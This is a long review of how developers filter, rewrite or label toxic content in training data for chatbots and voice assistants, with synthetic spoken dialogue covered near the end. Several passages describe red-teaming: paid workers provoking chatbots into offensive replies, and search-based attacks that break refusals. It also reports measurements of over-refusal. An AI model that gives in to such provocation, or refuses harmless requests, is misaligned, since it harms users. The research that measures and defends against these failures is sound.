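### Harmful pages and pages about harm

An article on helping a suicidal friend shares many words with a post that encourages suicide. If a filter deletes both, the assistant loses material it needs to answer a user in danger. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of web data, therefore sorts pages into three classes. Safe pages are unrelated to the harms in question. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, as a news report or a clinic's website might. Toxic pages promote the harm or explain how to commit it.

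They began with 1 million random web pages and used GPT-4o, with a deliberately broad prompt, to pick out about 50,000 that might be relevant. From these and some unrelated pages they assembled a test set of 491 pages, which two experts labelled independently with an agreement (alpha) of 0.77. They then wrote a stricter prompt, with which GPT-4o identified the toxic pages in the test set with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51.

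They used this prompt to label 3 million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are filtered collections built from Common Crawl.

| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Filters based on sexual and hateful keywords had not removed all harmful content. FineWeb had a higher share of toxic pages about self-inflicted harm than unfiltered Common Crawl (1.6% against 0.9%). Most of these pages were about extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, and such pages may not contain any word on a list of obscenities. Voice assistants built on a text model, as Moshi is, can inherit such material.

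Running GPT-4o over an entire web collection would be very expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer. Its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.81. Those figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so repeating one of GPT-4o's mistakes counts as correct. Scores against human labels would probably be lower. HarmFormer also did much worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44, partly because it confused pages that report hateful statements with pages that make them. Hate is the category closest to the insults in a dialogue corpus, so recall on such a corpus may be lower than 0.81.

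The prompt did not transfer well to other models. With the same instructions, recall on the experts' test set fell to 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 for Gemma 2 and 0.03 for a small version of DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may be more consistent. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested recent models with the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky, and 95 to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the instructions became more or less detailed. Different models also usually agreed, but they could still make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not replace hand labels.

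### Correcting for the classifier's errors

The following numbers are illustrative. A corpus has 1,000,000 turns, of which 2% are harmful. The classifier catches 81% of the harmful turns and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and the developer removes everything it flags.

| | Removed | Left in the corpus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful turns | 16,200 | 3,800 | 20,000 |
| Harmless turns | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
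| All turns | 26,000 | 974,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 974,000 remaining turns, 3,800 (0.39%) are harmful, about a fifth of the original rate. Harmful answers from a model trained on these turns may not fall by the same proportion. Of the turns removed, 38% were harmless.

The classifier flagged 2.6% of the corpus, which overstates the true rate of 2%. The hand labels allow a correction. Let *q* be the share of turns flagged, *r* the recall, *f* the share of harmless turns wrongly flagged, and π the true rate of harm. Flags come from harmful turns the classifier caught and harmless turns it got wrong, so

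$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

With the numbers above, π = (0.026 − 0.01) / (0.81 − 0.01) = 0.02, which is the correct rate. The answer is very sensitive to *f*. A developer who believed that *f* was 1.5% would calculate a rate of 1.4%, so it is worth labelling many harmless turns to estimate *f* precisely. Recall and *f* can also differ between forum posts and phone calls, and the correction works only if the developer estimates them separately for each source.

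In a cleaner corpus, most flags may be wrong. If only 0.2% of the million turns were harmful, the same classifier would catch 1,620 of them and flag 9,980 harmless ones, so 86% of its flags would be mistakes. Precision on a published test is therefore a poor guide to precision on a corpus with a different rate of harm. Mendu and colleagues, for example, measured HarmFormer's precision of 0.88 on a test set from which they had left out most of the safe pages.

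### What recordings add

For *DeToxy*, a labelled collection of English speech, Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021) had three professional annotators judge utterances from existing speech corpora, using both the recordings and the transcripts. In the Switchboard phone calls, 456 of about 260,000 utterances (0.18%) were toxic. In MSP-Podcast, a podcast corpus, the rate was 0.95%. Two corpora are too few to establish a general difference between phone calls and podcasts.

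Switchboard also shows that nearly all of a classifier's flags can be wrong in a clean corpus. Ghosh and colleagues first ran a text classifier over many corpora and kept those in which it flagged at least 10% of the utterances. If they applied that rule to Switchboard as described, the classifier flagged at least 26,000 utterances, and at least 98% of those flags were wrong, because people found only 456 toxic utterances in the corpus.

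Most classifiers need a transcript, and transcription errors make them less accurate. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, a text classifier had an F1 score of 0.93 with human transcripts but only 0.72 to 0.74 with automatic ones. The speech recognisers got between 27% and 43% of words wrong. A model that worked directly on the audio scored 0.88. Current recognisers are far more accurate, so the gap should be smaller today, but people talking over each other on a podcast are still harder to transcribe than one person reading aloud. A developer can measure the effect of transcription errors by correcting the transcripts in the hand-labelled sample and running the classifier again.

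Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone, which a speech-to-speech model can copy along with the words. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues built a collection of 32,561 clips, of which 6,728 are toxic only in tone. To get enough examples, they had GPT-4o write harmless sentences and a synthesiser read them in the voices of suitable characters.

General audio models had trouble with these clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 62% of those that were sarcastic only in tone and 23% of those that were sexual only in tone, and GPT-4o Audio identified 31% and 11%. Both models are now old. A classifier that Ba and colleagues trained on their own collection identified 92% of the sarcastic clips and 98% of the sexual ones, but its training clips came from the same synthesiser, so it may partly have learned to recognise the synthesiser's characters. On DeToxy's recordings its accuracy, averaged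 over toxic and harmless clips, was 72%, only slightly better than GPT-4o Audio's 69%. For now, a developer who cares about tone should have labellers listen to the recordings as well as read them.

Ba and colleagues state that DeToxy's labels rest on text alone, which contradicts Ghosh and colleagues' own account. The two groups also defined toxicity differently. The appendix to *Beyond Content* (2026) reports that 9,921 of 296,717 real recordings (3.3%) were toxic, many of them from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. Ghosh and colleagues had dropped LibriSpeech because so little of it looked toxic. Ba and colleagues count sarcasm, horror and politically sensitive material, which a novel can easily contain. Few developers would want to remove all of that, so a published toxicity rate is of little use without the definition of toxicity used.

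### Dialects and the names of groups

Classifiers make more mistakes about some speakers than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, its Perspective API rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Abusive comments often name the groups they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. Classifiers can also miss abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

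Better transcripts do not seem to solve this. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, labelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips and found errors in 21% of the automatic transcripts. Correcting them improved the text classifiers overall but hardly changed how often they wrongly flagged clips that mentioned a group. Giving a classifier the recording did help. With only the transcript, one model wrongly flagged clips that mentioned a group more often than other clips, but with the sound as well, it did so less often. However, with the sound it also had the lowest F1 score of the four systems in the study, so a developer who used it would get fewer false alarms but miss more insults.

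Most of the evidence on dialect comes from text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 automatic filters that developers use to choose training text, including toxicity classifiers, treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with white Americans. The word list used to filter the C4 collection had an especially large effect. It removed 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those in African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

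Some of those documents may have deserved removal, and some were not really in the dialect. Deas and colleagues identified them with a program that human annotators often disagreed with, and nearly 15% of the documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The list did not do its intended job very well either. Annotators judged that 29% of the dialect texts the list let through were unsuitable for a language model to produce, many of them because they contained respelled or half-censored swear words. Of the 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than lyrics or tweets, so the bias may be milder in recorded phone calls than in forum threads.

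Newer classifiers still have the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested language models and purpose-built moderation models on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. The systems differed widely, and they did worst on a slur reclaimed in Black communities.

An average error rate can hide this. Suppose that 50,000 of the 980,000 harmless turns in the worked example are in African American Language, and that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 1%. It would remove 2,500 of them instead of 500, yet the overall rate of false flags would rise only from 1% to 1.2%. To detect the difference, the developer needs a separate sample of harmless turns for each dialect, labelled by people who speak it. Running the same classifier on the finished assistant will not reveal the problem because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, a tool that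 filters the training data and then grades the model makes the same mistakes both times.

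## Removing, rewriting or labelling harmful conversations

When an audit finds harmful turns in a corpus, the developer can delete them, rewrite them, or keep them and label them as harmful. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) includes an exchange in which one person calls a man ugly and the other answers, "So are you!" Deleting the exchange removes both lines from the training data. Rewriting it might mean keeping the remark and replacing the answer with a civil one. Labelling it keeps both lines and adds a marker meaning "unsafe," and the developer can later ask the model for safe replies.

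### Deleting harmful exchanges

Deleting harmful conversations from the training data requires only a classifier to find them, and it adds no delay when the assistant speaks. It also keeps working after the developer releases the model openly. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off a separate filter on its replies, but they would have to train the model further to teach it insults it never learned.

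Xu and colleagues at Facebook tested two ways of deleting Reddit conversations before training small chatbots. One rule dropped an exchange if a classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it. The other dropped every post by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged. The researchers then gave each chatbot Reddit threads to continue and ran a classifier over its replies. The classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from a chatbot trained on all the data, 5.8% from one trained without the flagged exchanges and 11.1% from one trained without the frequent offenders' posts. Deleting by author worked less well even though it discarded 70% of the data, compared with 30% for deleting exchanges. Many people who are usually civil are occasionally rude, and deleting by author kept their rude posts.

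The main weakness of deletion is that users will still be rude to the assistant. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may include unprovoked abuse, and a 2015 study in which people swore almost 30 times as much at the chatbot Cleverbot as at another person. A model trained without insults has no examples of how to answer them well. Chatbots of that period also often copied the user's words, so they could repeat the insult.

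Training on politer material can therefore improve ordinary conversation without helping much when someone provokes the model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Reddit-trained chatbot on friendly conversations between paid workers. The classifier then flagged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit threads, down from 19.3%. But in conversations where people had tried to make chatbots say something offensive, human judges found 55.0% of its replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% before. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports a similar pattern for general language models. Further training on cleaner text made toxic output rarer when the models wrote without a prompt, but some prompts still produced it.

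These models had all learned from unclean text before training on cleaner data, so Xu and colleagues argue that developers must filter the pretraining data too. That is harder for developers who build a voice assistant on another company's text model.

### Deleting repeated recordings

Duplicates are simpler to target. The same advertisement or viral clip may occur many times in web audio, and a model can learn to reproduce it, including the speaker's voice and any background music. Défossez and colleagues measured this in Moshi. They searched its training data for the most frequent segment, choosing one that was 16 seconds long and easy to recognise. For each version of the model, they generated 100,000 samples and counted exact copies of the segment, checking the matches by hand.

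The model trained on the raw collection reproduced the segment in 0.13 to 0.19% of samples when it generated sound without a prompt at the usual settings for randomness. When prompted with the segment's first three seconds, it produced the rest in 98 to 100% of samples. Défossez and colleagues then filtered frequent segments out of the training data, and the resulting model produced no copies, even with the prompt. A version fine-tuned for conversation on the unfiltered collection did not reproduce the segment either, but they warn that someone could undo the fine-tuning.

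The experiment followed only one segment, which was not harmful, but it still gives a good reason to remove repeated copies of an abusive rant. A model is much less likely to recite something that appears only once in its training data, and removing copies loses almost no variety. It will not help with the more common problem of many people each insulting someone in their own words.

### Rewriting harmful text

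Deleting a web page about a massacre also removes the historical information it contains. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful web pages while changing its presentation. Their text models were small by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5, with a short reason for each score. Two cheaper models, a general language model with the same instructions and a small classifier trained on 10,000 scored examples, then scored the full collection. Where the two disagreed, the researchers used the higher score, which catches more of the harmful pages but also raises more false alarms.

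For pages scoring 1 to 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote new versions that explained the risks or the historical context. It worked from 12 prompts, with formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. One original was a web listing for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was. The rewritten collection came to more than 100 billion tokens.

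The researchers rewrote pages scoring 4 or 5 as conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They then turned these refusals into "moral education" articles explaining why the harmful behaviour is wrong. This trained the model on the same lesson outside the question-and-answer format.

They also labelled harmful passages by inserting a special marker at random points, with the markers amounting to 5% of the passage's length. When the model generates a reply, a program called Safe Beam Search keeps several possible continuations. At each step it discards the half with the highest predicted probability of leading to the marker, then chooses among the rest by ordinary probability.

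Maini and colleagues compared the models by fine-tuning all of them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Every model then refused almost all harmful requests, regardless of its pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics problems. Although these problems are harmless, training on them tends to weaken refusals, and the models now differed widely in how often they refused harmful requests.

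| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above and refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% |
| The above and markers, with Safe Beam Search | About 8% |

Rewriting did better than deletion by about ten percentage points. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe pages did worst because it had not learned how to respond to unsafe material. But keeping only pages that score 0 is a very strict filter. It removes many pages that merely discuss a harmful subject, such as news reports, along with those that promote it. The 43.8% is therefore weaker evidence against deleting only the worst pages.

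The researchers describe moral education as the largest gain, but refusal conversations produced a bigger drop in their figures (8.5 points against 5.1). They added the parts in a fixed order, so the table cannot show how well moral education would work without the refusals. The last row changes both the training data and how the model chooses its words. When the researchers introduced the markers only during fine-tuning, the model fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests, so most of the benefit depended on including them in pretraining.

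Rewriting takes more computation than deletion because a language model has to generate all the new text, and it can introduce mistakes. The refusals could also make a model too cautious. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no overall increase in refusals, though they mention a modest increase elsewhere in the paper.

### When to introduce the rewritten text

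In the first experiments, the model was trained on rewritten pages and refusals from the start of pretraining. In a January 2026 study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, members of the same team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues) tested whether it was better to wait. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe pages and adding the rewritten pages and other special material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

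The best time to start depended on how the model generated its replies. With ordinary generation, where the model picks each token from its ten most likely choices, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction training. The model that saw only safe pages throughout was the least safe before instruction training. After the mathematics training, starting at about 20% worked best. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages. The researchers suggest that the model needs a long time to learn to reliably link the marker to harmful content.

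Attacks that use a computer search to find strings of text that break down a model's refusals were an exception. With Safe Beam Search, models that began training on safe text resisted these attacks better than one that had seen the special material from the start. The timing of that material made no noticeable difference with ordinary generation.

Sam and colleagues also tested general ability. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

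| Special material enters after | Safe-only tokens before that | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 600 billion | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The averages are close, but the model trained only on safe pages answered fewer than half as many factual questions as the model given rewritten pages from the start. This fits the argument that deleting pages loses facts that rewriting preserves. All the scores are low because the models are small, and the gap might be different between larger models.

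A later start also means less special material in total, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this material did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. For voice assistants, timing matters mainly to developers who train their own text model, as Moshi's did, because those who start from a finished model can no longer choose when to introduce the material.

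### Keeping the insult and changing the reply

Xu and colleagues had tried a smaller version of this idea in 2020. They kept offensive remarks in the training data, but whenever a classifier flagged a remark or its reply, they replaced the reply with one that changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. The chatbot learned, for example, to answer the remark about the ugly man with a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. They called this "baking in" safety, because the finished chatbot no longer needed the classifier.

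They also wanted a classifier that could recognise the tricks people play on chatbots, so they asked paid workers to chat naturally with a chatbot while trying to get it to say something offensive. The worker marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three others checked the labels. The collection has 5,784 conversations and about 79,000 turns, roughly 40% of them offensive. Workers succeeded more often when told to ask open questions about sensitive subjects, since existing classifiers already caught swearing. They also did better later in a conversation, as they learned the chatbot's weaknesses.

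A classifier trained partly on these conversations was much better at judging new ones than classifiers trained without them, with an F1 score of 0.81 compared with about 0.61. Xu and colleagues used the better classifier as a filter, replacing unsafe replies and any reply to an unsafe remark with a change of subject.

A chatbot that always changed the subject would avoid causing offence, but people wouldn't want to talk to it. The researchers therefore also showed workers pairs of conversations, one with the original chatbot and one with a safer version, and asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation. A score of 50% means the two were equally popular.

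| Chatbot | Acceptable replies when provoked | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | – |
| Trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% |
| Original with a standard safety filter | 87.2% | 45% |
| Original with a filter trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| Original with a filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |

Only the filter for sensitive topics, such as politics and medical advice, made the chatbot clearly less popular. It interrupted 8% of replies in ordinary conversation, while the filter trained on provoked conversations interrupted 0.3%. The wording of the safe reply also affected popularity. Workers preferred a chatbot trained to give a stock apology only 40% of the time, presumably because an apology gives people less to talk about than a new topic does.

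Training the replies into the chatbot made it safer, but less so than a filter using the same classifier. The chatbot also changed the subject in 66% of its replies when continuing Reddit threads, compared with 0.2% in friendly conversations. Changing the subject might be tolerable with a troll, but it would be a terrible way to answer someone who mentions suicide. Xu and colleagues did not study replies to people at risk of self-harm. A developer today would want the replacement reply to address what the user said, and current language models can write such replies.

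Labelling alone was less successful. The researchers trained a small chatbot with a marker on each reply showing whether a classifier considered it safe. When they asked for safe replies, the classifier flagged 6.1% as unsafe, compared with 16.1% for a chatbot trained without markers. When they asked for unsafe replies, it flagged 74.4%. A chatbot trained on labelled harmful replies can therefore still produce them, and someone with access to an open model could ask for them. The researchers also tried labels for conversational style, but setting the chatbot to "calm" did not help under provocation, when calm was most needed. Judges accepted 60.0% of its replies, compared with 62.2% for a chatbot with no style set.

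### Keeping some toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for keeping harmful text. It argues that a model must represent toxicity clearly before a developer can steer it away from toxic answers.

A language model represents each passage as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. Models have to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so some directions overlap. If a model was trained on little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the direction for something harmless, such as slang. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also damage its use of slang.

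Li and colleagues measure this overlap, or entanglement, for a concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each *v* is an arrow of length one in the direction of a concept. The value is 0 if the arrow for concept *i* is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. They first trained tiny models with 12 artificial concepts and only four dimensions. Some overlap was unavoidable, since the average entanglement cannot fall below 0.43 in that case. As they added examples of a rare concept, its entanglement fell towards the average for the others.

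They then trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, the filtered web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25%. The amount of C4 text stayed the same. They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns minority groups, and 3,000 from the collection released with *RealToxicityPrompts*. Perspective API rated the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 100.

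| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan: ToxiGen | No 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
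| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With any of the corrections, the model trained on them was less toxic than the one trained without them. The advantage was large for preference training and steering, but small for ordinary fine-tuning. Steering shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it generates text. It worked best with 10% 4chan text, but Li and colleagues advise other developers to find their own figure by experiment.

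Strong steering also reduced the models' general language ability, especially in the model trained on 4chan data. Its average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Comparing the two at the same steering strength therefore somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the other model with medium steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model had a lower prediction error (2.65 against 2.72), was much less toxic on ToxiGen (16.3 against 28.3), and was about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

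The model trained without 4chan data had still seen some toxic text, since the Microsoft audit classed 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on much more. A developer who knows that a forum corpus is 2% harmful should not conclude from this experiment that the corpus needs more abuse.

### How far the findings conflict

Xu and colleagues found that deleting harmful conversations from the training data made a model's replies less offensive. Li and colleagues' results agree: adding toxic text made a model more toxic when it was not corrected after training. A developer who doesn't plan to correct the model later should therefore delete the harmful conversations.

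Maini and colleagues' model trained on safe pages did slightly worse than the one trained on unaltered text. This need not contradict Xu and colleagues' result, because Maini and colleagues counted how often a model fulfilled harmful requests, while Xu and colleagues counted offensive replies. A model can politely explain how to scratch a neighbour's car. Deletion may therefore reduce direct offence but do little about encouragement of wrongdoing, or even make it worse.

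Li and colleagues also tried attacks designed to make their models fulfil harmful requests. Before steering, the attacks succeeded about equally often on models trained with 4chan text (82%) and without it (80%). After strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time on models trained with it and 46% on those trained without it. With 200 requests, that is a difference of 15 successful attacks, some of which could be chance. The difference is in the same direction as Maini and colleagues' five-point gap, but neither is large enough to justify keeping harmful text for this purpose alone.

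The disagreement is about the form harmful material should take in a model's training data. Maini and colleagues replace the original text with explanations and refusals, while Li and colleagues keep it raw and rely on later correction. Neither group compared the two approaches in the same model, and they also corrected their models differently. Maini and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues found that raw toxic text gave only a small benefit with that method. Rewriting looks like the safer choice for a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model later, because Maini and colleagues tested that situation. Keeping raw text makes more sense for a developer who controls the finished model and will use preference training.

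Deletion may still be best for specialised dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, because an assistant doesn't need it to answer an insult well. Sam and colleagues cite work by Kyle O'Brien and others in which filtering the pretraining data made openly released models harder to tamper with.

### Applying this to recorded speech

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text models. Moshi's deduplication experiment used a voice model, but it measured copying, not harm. The pretraining findings probably apply to the text model inside a voice assistant, but it is much less certain that they apply to the later stages, when the model learns from recordings.

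Deletion is also more wasteful for recordings, because two-track conversations are scarce and, as Lu and colleagues point out, no other data directly teaches full-duplex behaviour. Cutting a single turn disrupts the conversation's timing, so a developer may be tempted to drop the whole call. Suppose a call has 100 harmless turns and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 63% of such calls. A developer can tolerate that loss with the 282,634 hours of English podcasts that Nakata and colleagues collected, but hardly with Fisher's 2,000 hours of phone calls.

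Developers already discard many recordings for reasons other than harmful content. The full-duplex model in *DiffuPlex* (2026) was trained on Seamless Interaction, a collection of face-to-face conversations with a separate channel for each speaker. Its developers excluded 21,717 of about 64,000 sessions for faults such as long silences or one person doing most of the talking. Any filter for harmful content would remove more.

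If a developer rewrites a conversation, the new words need a new recording. A synthesiser has to read them, which loses the natural timing of the original conversation. The developer is then close to producing synthetic dialogue from scratch.

Two-track recordings allow an easier compromise. *DiffuPlex* used most sessions twice, with each speaker in turn as the assistant. If one speaker is abusive and the other stays calm, a developer could keep only the version in which the calm speaker is the assistant. The model would then receive the abuse as input and learn from a decent answer to it. If both speakers are usually pleasant but the one playing the assistant makes one nasty remark, the developer could leave the recording intact and exclude that remark from the training objective. Both methods depend on correctly identifying the speaker, which is easy with Fisher but harder with podcasts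 whose speakers were separated by software.

### One developer's practice in late 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the company combined several of these methods in a large text model with open weights. The company removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. It left filters tailored to individual harms for future models. It did most of its work on harmful answers after pretraining.

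For fine-tuning, Reflection AI repeatedly trained a model, looked for prompts that made it give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, and added those prompts to the next round of training data. Xu and colleagues collected provoked conversations in a similar way, but Reflection AI also looked for over-refusal. In the final version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning data for a separate safety model, whose behaviour the company later merged into Beam. In some conversations, earlier turns broke the company's rules, but the company trained the model only on the last turn, where the assistant recovered and refused.

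The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded the safety model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Compared with the previous stage, the model refused 8.3% more harmful requests but answered 10.5% fewer harmless ones. Merging its behaviour into Beam reversed much of both changes. In the company's tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

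## Producing synthetic spoken dialogue

Instead of deleting or rewriting harmful turns in conversations that other people started, a developer can produce new conversations. This takes six steps: choose topics and speakers, write a script, check it, synthesise both voices, add noise and interruptions, and check the audio. The first three steps are much the same for text chatbots. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as creating a seed, generating the turns and filtering the results.

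Moshi is a useful worked example, although it dates from 2024. Arora and colleagues describe it as the first open-source speech-to-speech model that could hold a conversation in real time, and later work builds on it. *RetroThinker* (September 2026), a paper on speech models, still presents Moshi's design as its technical background.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built SpeechDialogueFactory, an open toolkit that plans, writes, voices and checks conversations. Wu and colleagues trained their 2026 full-duplex model on about thirty times as much synthetic speech as Moshi's makers produced.

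| | Moshi | SpeechDialogueFactory | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | Over 20,000 hours | About 146 hours, released as samples | 600,000 hours |
| Source of the words | Scripts by Kyutai's own text model | Scripts by Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 | Mostly web text cut into turns, plus scripts by three text models |
| Who is talking | A user and Moshi | Two invented characters | A user and an assistant |
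| Voices | One actor for Moshi, varied voices for users | 17 speakers in English, 35 in Chinese | More than 20,000 speakers |

### Choosing topics and speakers

A language model given the same instruction thousands of times tends to write similar conversations. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues based their question-and-answer scripts on different texts, such as Wikipedia articles. Défossez and colleagues had done the same for Moshi, using passages from Wikipedia and StackExchange on topics from history to cooking. Défossez's team also wrote short descriptions of Moshi and of Kyutai, so that some scripts would teach the assistant to answer questions about itself.

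Wang and colleagues use a language model to plan the speakers as well as the topic. The plan is a form with 26 fields, including the time and place, each character's age and personality, and how the mood should change. Users can specify as much of this as they like, and the model fills in the rest. They warn that when a prompt doesn't specify a culture, the model defaults to the settings most common in its training data.

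The moods in their sample conversations show a similar tendency. Four cheerful or curious categories, such as "grateful" and "enthusiastic," account for 54% of the turns. Only 1.1%, or about 480 of 43,000 turns, are angry or frustrated. Because the speakers are two characters talking to each other, even those few may not be aimed at the listener. An assistant trained on these conversations would get almost no practice with users who shout at it. To provide that practice, a developer has to specify rude, distressed and very young users in the plan and set a share for each.

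Developers can measure variety automatically, but only in the wording. Soudani and colleagues describe one measure that divides the number of different words or word pairs in a collection by the total number. Another compares each generated sentence with all the others to calculate how much they overlap. Developers could use either measure to detect an assistant that begins every answer with "Great question!", but not to discover that every user in the collection is polite.

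### Writing words that people can say

Open Hermes, the chatbot data that Défossez and colleagues first tried, contained web addresses and bullet points that do not work in speech. The answers were also organised for readers, so removing the formatting would not have been enough. For example, a written answer about cleaning a shower head might have eight bullet points, but someone listening while they clean needs to hear one step at a time, with time to do each.

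Kyutai instead used the same collection to help generate new dialogues. It fine-tuned its text model, Helium, on Open Hermes and transcripts of real conversations, then had Helium write the dialogues. Helium presumably learned to follow instructions from Open Hermes and how people talk from the transcripts.

Helium wrote each general-knowledge script in two steps. It first used a passage to write a two-sentence summary of a possible conversation between Moshi and a user called Blake. It was then prompted with the passage and the summary to write the full transcript, with short turns and some backchannels. The second prompt also described Moshi as knowledgeable about the topic. That works well for a chat about history, but in a chat about chest pain it could teach the assistant to sound like a doctor (the impostor effect), so a developer would want a different instruction for health topics.

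Other scripts trained Moshi in particular skills. In some, the user asks it to speak angrily or like a pirate. In others, Moshi does sums and answers trivia questions, both of which it was initially bad at. Défossez and colleagues also put misspellings in some of the user's questions to imitate mispronounced words, and had Moshi ask the user to repeat or clarify the question.

Wang and colleagues added a stage between the plan and the dialogue, in which the model describes the scene, how each character behaves and how the conversation develops. The model then writes the whole conversation at once and labels each turn with an emotion, a speaking speed and a pause length. In a test with 300 samples, a single direct prompt produced conversations of about four turns, while the full procedure produced about twelve. Coherence, as scored by a language model, also rose from 90 to 97 out of 100. Without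 the form, the extra stage still made the conversations longer and somewhat more coherent than those from the direct prompt, but they scored slightly lower for naturalness.

Most of Wu and colleagues' synthetic speech has no script in this sense. For 530,000 of the 600,000 hours, they took ordinary web text from a filtered version of Common Crawl and split it into alternating user and assistant turns, ending a turn after one sentence 80% of the time. This was meant to teach a text model to understand speech and take turns. After this stage alone, the model could even answer spoken multiple-choice questions, although the data contained none. Wu and colleagues attribute this ability to the text model's earlier training.

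However, this method loses much of the control over harmful content that synthetic dialogue offers, because members of the public wrote the words and only the voices are artificial. If a web page contains an insult, alternating the speakers may assign that sentence to the assistant, and the model then learns to say it. The Microsoft audit found toxic pages even in filtered web collections, so a developer using this method needs to check the text as carefully as they would check a forum corpus.

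### Checking the scripts

Synthesising speech takes far more computation than writing text, so it makes sense to discard bad scripts first. In SpeechDialogueFactory, a language-model judge scores each conversation for consistency with the plan, coherence and naturalness. For consistency alone, it answers 19 questions with scores from 0 to 100. None of the three criteria concerns harm, so a coherent, natural conversation in which one character talks another into drink-driving could pass.

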